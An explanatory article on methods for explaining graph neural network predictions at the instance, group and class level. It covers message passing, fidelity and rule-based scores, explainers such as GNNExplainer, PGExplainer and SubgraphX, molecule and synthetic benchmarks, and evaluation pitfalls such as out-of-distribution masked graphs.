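# Explaining graph neural networks at the level of the instance, the group and the class

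## What the three levels of explanation are

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a payment network as a graph with accounts as nodes and transfers as edges. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that might encode an atom's element or an account's age. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) covers twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, fraud detection and climate modelling.

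Like other neural networks, a GNN gives a prediction without an explanation. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method for explaining a GNN's predictions, and many others have followed. Most are post-hoc explainers, which work on a GNN that is already trained, while a self-explainable GNN produces an explanation along with its prediction. The methods also differ in whether they explain a single prediction, the predictions for a group of similar inputs, or everything the model puts in one class.

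### Message passing

A GNN works by giving every node a vector, called its representation, and updating that vector from the vectors of the node's neighbours. At the start the vector is just the node's features. Each layer then performs three steps for every node $v$, which Ying and colleagues write as

$$m_{uv}^{l} = \text{MSG}(h_u^{l-1}, h_v^{l-1}, r_{uv})$$

$$M_v^{l} = \text{AGG}(\{m_{uv}^{l} : u \in N(v)\})$$

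$$h_v^{l} = \text{UPDATE}(M_v^{l}, h_v^{l-1})$$

Here $h_v^{l}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $r_{uv}$ is the type of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as a single or double bond. Each layer computes a message from each neighbour, pools the messages, and combines the result with the node's previous representation. The pooled result must not depend on the order of the neighbours, so pooling is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. The same trained weights are used for every node, so one network can handle molecules of ten atoms and of fifty.

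When a nitro group (NO2) is attached to a ring, its nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygen atoms and to a carbon atom in the ring. Before the first layer, the carbon's vector encodes only that it is carbon. After one layer, it also reflects the neighboring nitrogen, and the nitrogen's vector reflects the two oxygens and the carbon. In the second layer, the carbon receives a message from the updated nitrogen, so its vector now carries some information about the oxygens two bonds away. After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $L$ steps of it and nothing further away.

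In node classification, the GNN labels single nodes, often within one large graph, and a classifier takes each node's final vector as its input. In graph classification, the GNN gives one label to a whole graph, so an extra step, the readout, pools the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives fraud detection in transaction networks as an example of node classification and predicting drug properties as an example of graph classification.

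The reason for a node's label must lie within $L$ steps of that node, a region that Ying and colleagues call its computation graph, whereas the reason for a graph's label can lie anywhere in the graph. "Instance" therefore means a node and its surroundings in node classification, and an entire graph in graph classification.

### Three questions about one model

Suppose a chemist uses a GNN to classify 200 molecules as mutagenic (liable to cause mutations in DNA) or harmless. The numbers below are invented. "Amine" means the NH2 group, a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens.

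| | Contains nitro | Contains amine, no nitro | Contains neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN's label: mutagenic | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| GNN's label: harmless | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |

An instance-level explanation is the part of a single input (its nodes, edges or features) that accounts for the model's prediction. The chemist could use one to understand why the model classified a particular molecule as mutagenic. For graph structure, *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a compact subgraph $G_e$ of the input $G$ to which the GNN gives the same label as it gives to $G$. The paper also defines a counterfactual explanation, which is a graph as close as possible to $G$ that gets a different label. For most of the 60 nitro compounds in the example, the explanation would presumably be the nitro group. For the 10 molecules with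 neither group, it has to be something else, and the table doesn't show what.

Or the chemist could ask for a class-level explanation of when the model calls molecules mutagenic in general. The answer might be a prototype, which is one graph that represents the class or part of it. It might also be a pattern, which is a small subgraph (called a motif) or a condition whose presence can be checked in any molecule. Or it might be a rule that combines several patterns.

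Definitions of class-level explanation differ slightly. Chen and colleagues start from all the graphs that the GNN assigns to class $c$ and look for a distinctive subgraph that is common among them and that the GNN also assigns to $c$ when given the subgraph alone. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, require only that the explanation describe the model's general behaviour without reference to any particular input. Under this looser definition, a method may build a graph from scratch to push the class score as high as possible, but Yuan and colleagues warn that such a graph may not exist in the real world. They add that class-level explanations require less work from experts, who have to go through instance-level explanations one input at a time. *PAGE* (2022), which presents a method for finding class prototypes, similarly argues that getting from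 instance-level explanations to a picture of the whole model takes further work, first to extract the recurring patterns and then to combine them.

A group-level explanation falls between the other two levels and identifies what a set of inputs smaller than a class have in common. The set is typically a cluster of inputs to which the GNN gives similar representations. If the 30 amine compounds in the example had vectors close together and far from those of the nitro compounds, they would be a natural group. One class may well need several group-level explanations.

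### What papers call the levels

"Local" usually means instance-level, and "global" and "model-level" usually mean class-level. *GnnXemplar* (2025), which tested explanations on people, told its participants that local explanation means one explanation per node and global explanation means one per class. But exceptions to this usage are common enough to confuse readers.

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), on brain scans in dementia, uses "global" for a summary over an entire dataset, such as the average importance of each brain region across all patients, whichever class they are in. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to PGExplainer, a method that trains one network to pick out the important edges of any input. PGExplainer trains on many graphs, but each explanation it returns is for a single input, so Chen and colleagues list it as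 instance-level. *GIN-Graph* (2025) is the most confusing case because it uses both "local" and "global" for class-level explanations. A "local" explanation there is a small graph, such as a lone NO2 group, and a "global" one is a large graph that resembles a whole molecule.

"Group" has a similar problem, because some papers use it for all the graphs of one class. Ying and colleagues also use "multi-instance" for an explanation that covers a set of inputs, such as the nodes of a given class. By the definitions used here, that example is a class-level explanation, because the set is the whole class.

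### Scoring an explanation of one prediction

The usual test of an instance-level explanation is to edit the input and run the GNN again. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives to the class it predicted for the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation. Write $G \setminus S$ for the graph without the explanation. Over $N$ inputs, Yuan and colleagues define

$$\text{fidelity plus} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus S_i)\right]$$

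$$\text{fidelity minus} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p(G_i) - p(S_i)\right]$$

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

where $|S_i|$ and $|G_i|$ count the nodes, edges or features in the explanation and in the whole input. Fidelity plus is the fall in probability when the explanation goes, so higher is better. Fidelity minus is the fall when only the explanation stays, so lower is better. Higher sparsity means a smaller explanation.

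For example, the GNN might give one of the 60 nitro compounds, a molecule of 30 atoms, a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. If the probability is 0.30 without the nitro group and 0.85 with only the nitro group, then fidelity plus is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and fidelity minus is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The nitro group has three atoms, so sparsity is 1 − 3/30 = 0.90. A cruder version of both fidelity scores records only whether the label changed.

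Fidelity plus measures whether an explanation is necessary to the prediction, and fidelity minus measures whether it is sufficient. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared GNNExplainer, which looks for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, with CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a few edges whose removal changes it. On a set of molecules, GNNExplainer's subgraphs were sufficient in 97% of cases and necessary in 72%. CF-GNNExplainer's explanations were necessary in 96% but sufficient in only 7%, since removing a few edges can change a prediction that those edges alone would not produce.

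Neither fidelity score means much unless the sparsity is reported with it. *Zorro* (2021) points out that an explanation consisting of the entire input gets the highest possible fidelity plus. It also gets a perfect fidelity minus of zero, since nothing has changed. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods at the same sparsity. It also helps to know what a random choice would score. On one synthetic dataset, with sparsity fixed at 0.7, they found a fidelity plus of 0.49 for randomly chosen explanations, which might look respectable on its own, and 0.86 for SubgraphX, the best method they tried there. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that fidelity scores can mislead even at equal sparsity.

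The names are another hazard. The formulas above remain in current use, for instance in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), but plenty of papers flip or rename them:

- *PAGE* (2024), a generative explainer that shares its acronym with the 2022 prototype method, calls the fidelity minus formula "infidelity". Lower is still better.
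- *GInX-Eval* (2023) takes the absolute value of the difference, subtracts the average from 1 and calls the result "faithfulness", so that higher is better. Chen and colleagues do much the same with the version that looks only at labels.
- *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports a "probability of necessity", which equals the label version of fidelity plus, and a "probability of sufficiency", which equals 1 minus the label version of fidelity minus. Higher is better for both.

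So a "fidelity" of 0.9 may be excellent or terrible, depending on the paper. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of fidelity minus, which can be negative when the explanation alone makes the GNN more confident than the full graph did. Yuan and colleagues report −0.11 for SubgraphX on a dataset of tweets that they had turned into graphs, and the absolute value would make that result look the same as a loss of 0.11.

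### Scoring a rule for a class

A class rule gives an answer for every input, so one can compare its answers with the GNN's. Let $r(G) = 1$ if the rule assigns $G$ to the class and 0 if not, and let $g(G) = 1$ if the GNN does and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{rule fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[r(G_i) = g(G_i)\right]$$

$$\text{rule precision} = \frac{\sum_i r(G_i)\,g(G_i)}{\sum_i r(G_i)}$$

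$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i r(G_i)\,g(G_i)}{\sum_i g(G_i)}$$

Rule fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the GNN agree. Rule precision is the share of the rule's positives that the GNN also classifies as positive, and coverage is the share of the GNN's positives that the rule also classifies as positive. These are the accuracy, precision and recall of ordinary classification, with the GNN's prediction in place of the true label. Coverage also makes sense for a prototype or a motif if there is a way to decide which inputs it applies to.

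With that substitution, a rule that exactly describes a bad model should score 1.0 on all three measures, and a rule that is true of chemistry but not of the model should score poorly. *GIN-Graph* makes the related point that explaining a model differs from finding patterns in a dataset, even though the results may look alike when the model has learned the dataset perfectly.

For the 200 invented molecules the scores come out as follows.

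| Rule for "mutagenic" | Coverage | Rule precision | Rule fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nitro | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/65 = 0.92 | 155/200 = 0.775 |
| Contains nitro or amine | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/105 = 0.86 | 175/200 = 0.875 |
| Any molecule at all | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/200 = 0.50 |

The 155 agreements for the nitro rule are the 60 nitro compounds that the GNN calls mutagenic plus the 95 molecules without a nitro group that it calls harmless. Adding "or amine" gains 30 agreements and loses 10, and this net gain of 20 out of 200 raises rule fidelity by 0.10. Precision drops a little because the GNN calls only three in four of the newly covered molecules mutagenic. Someone who wants a reliable warning sign might still prefer the nitro rule, but the longer rule matches the model's behavior on more molecules. Neither rule covers the remaining 10 molecules that the GNN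 calls mutagenic.

Rule fidelity can be misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If the GNN had classified only 10 of the 200 molecules as mutagenic, a rule that applied to none of them would have a rule fidelity of 0.95 and a coverage of zero.

### The molecules and the planted motifs

Two real molecule datasets with nearly identical names appear throughout this literature. *RelEx* (2020) describes the smaller one, MUTAG, as 188 aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds built from seven kinds of atom. Its labels record whether each compound causes mutations in a bacterium. Yuan and colleagues note that carbon rings and NO2 groups may lead to mutagenic effects, and explanation papers commonly take it as a good sign when a method picks out the nitro group. But if all 188 molecules are nitro compounds, the presence of a nitro group cannot distinguish the classes, so a GNN that does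 well on MUTAG must be using something more, perhaps the number of nitro groups or the rings around them.

Mutagenicity, the larger collection, has 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms each, according to *NICE* (2026), which credits it to Kazius, McGuire and Bursi and treats both NO2 and NH2 as the correct explanation. Other papers use the names Mutagenicity and MUTAG inconsistently, so the number of graphs is a more reliable way to identify the dataset. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* calls the 4,337 molecules "Mutag", Chen and colleagues have a "MUTAG" of 2,951 graphs, and *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses a version of Mutagenicity with roughly 6,500.

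*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found a nitro group on a benzene ring in 448 of the 2,401 mutagens in the larger collection and 83 of the 1,936 non-mutagens. As a rule for predicting the true labels, not a GNN's output, "benzene ring with nitro" has a precision of 448/531 = 0.84 and a coverage of 448/2,401 = 0.19, and it classifies 53% of the molecules correctly. A rule that allowed nitro groups in other positions would cover more. These figures are much worse than those in the invented example, and most mutagens in the collection must have their label for some other reason. To get a dataset with a known answer, the paper kept only the 2,301 molecules that the rule classifies correctly and dropped the other 2,036.

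The same paper rejects NH2 as a correct explanation. It cites Debnath and colleagues, who published the original data, to argue that amines need activation by enzymes to become fully mutagenic and that the tests in the data did not include such activation. But Debnath and colleagues published the small collection, so the argument's link to the 4,337 molecules is mainly the shared name. A stronger reason the paper gives is that an earlier study had found very little correlation between NH2 and the label. *NICE*, published four years later, nevertheless counts NH2 as correct.

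Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, argue that laboratory labels like those in MUTAG may depend on subtler factors than the known chemical groups, so nobody can be certain of the right explanation. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* mentions a list of 39 structural motifs that chemists have linked to mutagenicity, of which papers cite the nitro group most often.

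Synthetic graphs involve no chemistry. The researcher generates a random graph, plants a motif in it and uses the motif to determine the label. BA-Shapes, a node classification task, starts from a random network of 300 nodes and attaches five-node motifs shaped like a house. A node's label depends on whether it lies in the base network or at one of three positions in a house. Tree-Cycle does the same with six-node rings on a tree. BA-2Motifs is a graph classification task in which every graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, which determines its class. Chen and colleagues also use BA-MultiShapes, where the motifs are a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three and to class 0 otherwise, so no single motif can explain either class.

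Planting a motif determines how the data are generated, but not what the GNN learns from them. The GNN that Chen and colleagues trained on BA-2Motifs classified every test graph correctly, so the house and the ring are at least plausible accounts of what it does. On BA-MultiShapes, however, their GNN reached an accuracy of only 0.71, so a faithful explanation of that model would have to depart from the planted rule. Nerini and colleagues object to planted motifs in general because they think an explanation has to match the model's behaviour, and a model may have learned patterns other than the planted ones.

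Proszewska and colleagues try to narrow the gap by giving real molecules artificial labels. Their benchmark has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks whose labels follow explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains a boron atom or has more than four rings. The GNNs come close to perfect scores on several of these tasks, so it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that they learned the intended rule. Unlike the nitro example, the benchmark also covers molecules that are labeled for what they lack. About 98% of the molecules contain no boron, so no atom in them explains the label. The benchmark counts an explainer as correct on these molecules only if no atom or bond stands out from the rest.

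## The case for explaining each prediction separately

People usually act on a GNN's predictions one at a time. A chemist decides whether to drop a molecule, and a bank decides whether to freeze an account. The case for instance-level explanation is that a general statement about the class can't settle such a decision, because a pattern that matters for the class may be absent from this input, or present but unimportant. In the invented example of 200 molecules, the rule "contains nitro" doesn't apply to 40 of the 100 molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic. The rule also wrongly predicts the GNN's output for five nitro compounds that it classifies as harmless. A chemist studying one of these would want to know what in the molecule outweighed the nitro group.

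Even within a single graph, an edge can matter for one prediction and not for another. Ying and colleagues imagine a GNN that predicts which sport each person in a social network will take up. It predicts basketball for someone with many friends who enjoy ball games, and sailing for someone whose friends, and friends of friends, prefer water sports. A friendship that accounts for the first prediction may be irrelevant to the second. Some GNNs learn an "attention" weight for each edge, but Ying and colleagues point out that these weights are of limited use as explanations because they stay the same whichever node's prediction one wants to explain.

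Class-level explanations have the same limitation. XGNN, an early class-level method, generates graph patterns to maximise the score of a class. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) criticises it because its output does not depend on the input and is less precise. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) claims that instance-level explanations are closer to how people and scientists reason, but supports this with no experiment on people.

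The basic argument is that a question about one input needs an answer about that input. This is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that the available methods give true answers.

### GNNExplainer: a mask for one input

GNNExplainer looks for the small subgraph $G_S$ and the few features $X_S$ that have the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

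$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The GNN is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph that leaves the GNN's output as certain as possible. Checking every candidate is not feasible, since a molecule with 30 bonds has $2^{30}$ subsets of bonds, or about a billion. GNNExplainer instead learns a soft mask, which can keep an edge partially:

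1. Give each edge an adjustable number, and use the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to squash it to a weight between 0 and 1. An edge with a weight of 0.3 then counts for three-tenths of its usual value.
2. Run the GNN on the masked graph and compute $-\log P(Y = \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the class it predicted for the full graph. This loss is small when the masked graph still gives the original prediction.
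3. Add a size penalty, which is the sum of the mask's values. Without it, a mask that kept every edge would do perfectly well.
4. Add an entropy penalty, $-m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$ for each edge weight $m$. An edge costs 0.69 at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.20 at 0.95, so this term pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.
5. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to reduce the total, leaving the GNN's own weights alone, and repeat.
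6. Discard the edges with low weights. The rest are the explanation.

A second mask selects features. Here, multiplying by zero is a poor way to remove something, because zero may be a meaningful value, such as the balance of an empty account. GNNExplainer therefore replaces a masked feature with a value $Z$ drawn at random from those the feature takes in the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

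The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The GNN gets the real value where the feature mask $F$ is 1 and the random value where it is 0.

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with gradients and attention weights on graphs with planted motifs. It was 17.1% more accurate on average at finding the motif's edges, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset, where the motifs are three-by-three grids hidden in a tree. The comparison was somewhat generous because they set the explanation's size to the motif's true size, which nobody knows in a real application.

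The method is also not guaranteed to find the best mask. Its derivation assumes that the loss is convex, with a single lowest point. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for neural networks but report good results anyway. But in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph from different random starting points and often got weakly correlated rankings of the edges. A chemist who runs it once could therefore get an explanation that a second run would not reproduce. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation.

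### PGExplainer: one network for many masks

GNNExplainer learns a new mask from scratch for every input, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, considered impractical for datasets with millions of instances. Their method, PGExplainer, trains one small neural network to produce masks for any input. For graph classification, the network takes the final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN gives to an edge's two endpoints, and returns a score for the edge:

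$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

For node classification, it also takes the vector of the node whose label is being explained, so the same edge can get different scores when different nodes are being explained.

The score sets the probability of keeping the edge, $e^{\omega}/(1+e^{\omega})$. For example, a score of 2 means a probability of 0.88. During training one would like to sample which edges to keep, but gradient descent can't work through a yes-or-no choice. PGExplainer gets around this by drawing a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computing a soft weight:

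$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the weights approach 0 or 1. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the difference between the GNN's prediction on the weighted graph and its original prediction, across all the training inputs. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the loss as this difference plus a penalty that keeps the explanation sparse.

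Once PGExplainer is trained, it can explain a new molecule with only one pass through each network. Luo and colleagues report that it was much faster than GNNExplainer and, in graph classification, up to 24.7% better at ranking edges in the planted or known explanation above other edges.

In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) argue that sharing one network has a drawback. PGExplainer scores each edge from vectors that reflect only nearby nodes. If a molecule has two distant groups, either of which is enough to make it mutagenic, PGExplainer can't take the first into account when it scores the second. Huang and colleagues argue that such a method can't be optimal when a class has several separate motifs. They also fault PGExplainer and ReFine, a related method, for assuming that each label has just one motif.

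### SubgraphX: searching for a connected piece

Both methods score edges separately and then assemble the best ones, which may not connect. SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches among connected subgraphs instead. It starts with the whole graph and prunes nodes one at a time until the remaining subgraph is small enough.

There are far too many orders of pruning to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. At each step it picks the pruning action $a$ with the highest value of

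$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph that remains after $a$, $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through $a$ so far, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has taken $a$. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much the search explores. Early on, the second term favours actions with few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, and the search concentrates on actions that have led to high-scoring subgraphs.

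The score itself is a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph $S$ as one player and every other node as another. If $P$ is the set of players and $f$ is the GNN's output for the predicted class, the score is

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq P \setminus \{S\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|P|-|T|-1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(T \cup \{S\}) - f(T)\right]$$

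This is a weighted average of how much $S$ adds to each possible set $T$ of other nodes. As an invented example, suppose $S$ is a nitro group and the only other nodes are two atoms, $a$ and $b$. Adding the nitro group raises the probability of "mutagenic" by 0.4 when neither atom is present, by 0.7 with $a$ alone, by 0.4 with $b$ alone, and by 0.7 with both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value is 0.55. Testing the nitro group alone would give 0.4 and miss its interaction with $a$.

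With 20 other atoms, there are more than a million sets to check. SubgraphX therefore considers only nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers, and estimates the average from a random sample of sets.

SubgraphX's more principled score has not made it clearly better than GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues compared the two methods on nine combinations of dataset and GNN design, matching the number of edges each selected. In seven of the nine, removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted label more often than removing SubgraphX's. They caution against reading this as a ranking, since the methods have different aims and SubgraphX can return only whole connected pieces of the graph.

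### Instance explainers in 2026

New papers use GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mainly as baselines. SeeExplainer (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that edges can matter more together than separately. Removing one bond of a nitro group may barely change the prediction even if removing the whole group would reverse it, so a method that tests edges one at a time can miss the group.

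SeeExplainer first divides the graph into clusters, which the paper calls granular balls. In a graph of $n$ nodes, it takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns every other node to a centre by searching outwards from them. A molecule of 30 atoms would start with about five clusters. SeeExplainer then tries to split each cluster in two, and accepts the split if the two halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the original ratio. A nitro group has two bonds and three atoms, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen would leave ratios of 0.5 and 0, so the group stays together. A chain of four atoms has a ratio of 0.75 and is split into two pairs, because their ratios of 0.5 add up to 1.

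Next, SeeExplainer removes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, and records how far the GNN's output falls. It keeps those whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single edge of the original graph does on average. The user doesn't have to train a mask or choose the size of the explanation.

The paper compares SeeExplainer with six other explainers on ten datasets, using two common GNN designs, GIN and GCN. Each explainer's score is its Fidelity+ minus its Fidelity−, in percentage points, averaged over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. SeeExplainer scored highest in all 20 comparisons. The table shows four of them, including its narrowest win, which was on DHFR, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit a particular enzyme.

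| Explainer | Mutagenicity, GIN | Mutagenicity, GCN | ENZYMES, GIN | DHFR, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeExplainer | 78.6 | 87.7 | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Eig-Search | 55.6 | 57.7 | 26.6 | 54.4 |
| GraphLime | 11.9 | 2.6 | 39.6 | −9.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 5.5 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| PGExplainer | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −4.4 |

An ablation on MUTAG with GIN suggests that the parts of the explanation work together. The full explanation scored 64.2, while the clusters alone scored 16.1 and the connecting edges alone scored 11.5.

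The size of the lead may be overstated. SeeExplainer's fidelity changed by less than one part in ten million between sparsity levels, which the paper presents as stability. But a method with no size setting returns the same explanation at every level, so the comparison was probably not at matched sparsity, and a larger explanation can more easily score well on both fidelity measures. The paper also defines its scores by the true label rather than the predicted one, which is awkward for ENZYMES, where the GIN model is right only 40% of the time. The clustering uses only the shape of the graph, so a nitro group stays whole for the same reason that any chain of three atoms would, whatever the GNN has learned about nitrogen.

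Another 2026 method, APEX, changes the GNN to make it easier to explain. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as all features at zero, to its real values and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. The contributions should sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the real input, but in an ordinary GNN one can only approximate them by sampling points on the path. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* replaces the GNN's usual non-linear function with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned number. Each layer then at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the output of $L$ layers has degree at most $2^L$ and its derivative at most $2^L - 1$. A standard rule of numerical integration can integrate such a derivative exactly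 using $2^{L-1}$ points. The paper's four-layer network needed eight points, and the error fell to the level of ordinary rounding error.

The change lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of five datasets and raised it slightly on the fifth. But APEX can't explain a GNN already trained with the usual functions. And although it calculates contributions exactly, they still depend on the choice of baseline, and the paper notes that they may not match an explanation that makes sense to people.

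### Graphs unlike any in training

Most of these methods run the GNN on altered graphs, and so do the fidelity scores used to compare them. An explanation consisting of two bonds is very different from the whole molecules in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* argues that this breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. If the GNN gives a lone nitro group a low probability of being mutagenic, fidelity scores can't show whether the GNN doesn't rely on nitro groups or whether its output for a three-atom graph is close to arbitrary.

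*GInX-Eval* found evidence of this problem when it compared the GNN's vectors for explanations with those for whole molecules. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules were closer to those for non-toxic molecules. Scores also depended on how the evaluator removed edges. Deleting them outright penalised explanations made of disconnected pieces, because messages could no longer pass between them.

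There are several replies, none of them complete:

- *Towards Robust Fidelity* proposes substitute scores that are less sensitive to the change in distribution. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, this line of work randomises the removal of edges or fine-tunes the model before scoring.
- *GInX-Eval* retrains the GNN on altered graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The drawback is that the retrained network is a different model, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored.
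- The APEX experiments leave every edge in place and swap the masked nodes' features with those of other nodes in the same graph, averaging over ten random swaps. This is a milder change, but the paper still treats fidelity only as a way to compare methods under one shared procedure.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a more radical test in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They object that high fidelity does not show that an explanation has found the true cause of a label. They instead train new GNNs with a penalty for relying on nodes that the explainer marked as irrelevant, then test them on graphs outside the training range, such as heavier molecules. An explainer's score is the percentage gain over a GNN trained without the penalty, so an improvement in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 would score 10%. The study covered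 eight explainers and 11,200 combinations of models and settings.

This test is useful to a chemist who wants to learn about chemistry, but it measures something other than fidelity. If a GNN relies on a misleading shortcut in its training data, a faithful explanation should reveal the shortcut, yet this scoring would penalize the explainer for doing so.

The distribution problem seems to me to be a reason for distrusting absolute fidelity values more than comparisons.

 

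If two explainers select the same number of edges and those edges are removed in the same way, a large gap between their results is still informative, as is a large gap between an explainer's results and those of random selection.

### What "removing an edge" means

Even when the number of edges to remove is fixed, there is more than one way to remove them. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so each has a weight of 1/3, and an evaluator removes two of the edges. If the evaluator deletes them from the graph, which Di Mauro and colleagues call structural deletion, the GNN recomputes the average and the remaining neighbour's weight rises to 1. If the evaluator instead sets the two messages to zero, which they call message suppression, the remaining neighbour's weight stays at 1/3.

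They prove that the two give identical results when a GNN adds up messages with fixed weights, as GIN does. In GCN, the weights depend on how many neighbours each node has, and in GATv2, which uses attention, the neighbours' weights must sum to one. In both models, removing an edge changes the weights of the remaining edges.

To measure how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for structural deletion and one for message suppression, and scored both versions under both operations. They removed the top-ranked 10% to 50% of edges and measured the fall in the GNN's raw score for the predicted class, using 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and GNN design. In all nine combinations with GIN, the two operations agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof implies. In nine of the 11 usable combinations with GCN or GATv2, each version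 did better under the operation used to build it, so the choice of operation determined which version ranked higher. On Mutagenicity with GCN, for example, the structural version led by 0.89 under structural deletion and trailed by 0.22 under message suppression.

The effect was less regular for GNNExplainer. The same ranking of edges got a measurably different score under the two operations in seven of the 11 combinations, but the two versions swapped places in only four, and the unstable restarts make even that result tentative. The original formula masks the graph's edges, whereas the version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, masks the messages after the GNN has computed the weights, so two papers that report results for "GNNExplainer" may have tested different versions of the method.

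Di Mauro and colleagues think the choice of operation depends on the question. Structural deletion tests whether a bank's model would still have flagged an account without a certain transfer, while message suppression tests which messages the model used, given the network as it is. When the question doesn't settle the choice, they recommend reporting both. Their experiments cover only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

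### Explanations that only encode the label

A more theoretical objection concerns the goal that these methods pursue. Researchers often describe it with the graph information bottleneck, which asks for an explanation $G'$ that retains little information about the input $G$ but a lot about the label $Y$:

$$\min_{G'} \; I(G, G') + \alpha H(Y \mid G')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The explanation's expected size is also limited. Huang and colleagues prove that this objective has a useless solution whenever the label is a fixed function of the graph, and in some more general cases.

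The proof starts with any explainer that minimises the objective and constructs a second one from it. The second explainer looks up only a molecule's label, then picks at random from the explanations that the first explainer gives to molecules with that label. Its output is just as informative about the label, so $H(Y \mid G')$ stays the same. The output contains no other information about the molecule, so $I(G, G')$ can't be higher. The second explainer is therefore also optimal, although a chemist learns nothing from its explanations beyond the label. In the extreme case, it could return one arbitrary bond for every mutagenic molecule and a different one for every harmless molecule.

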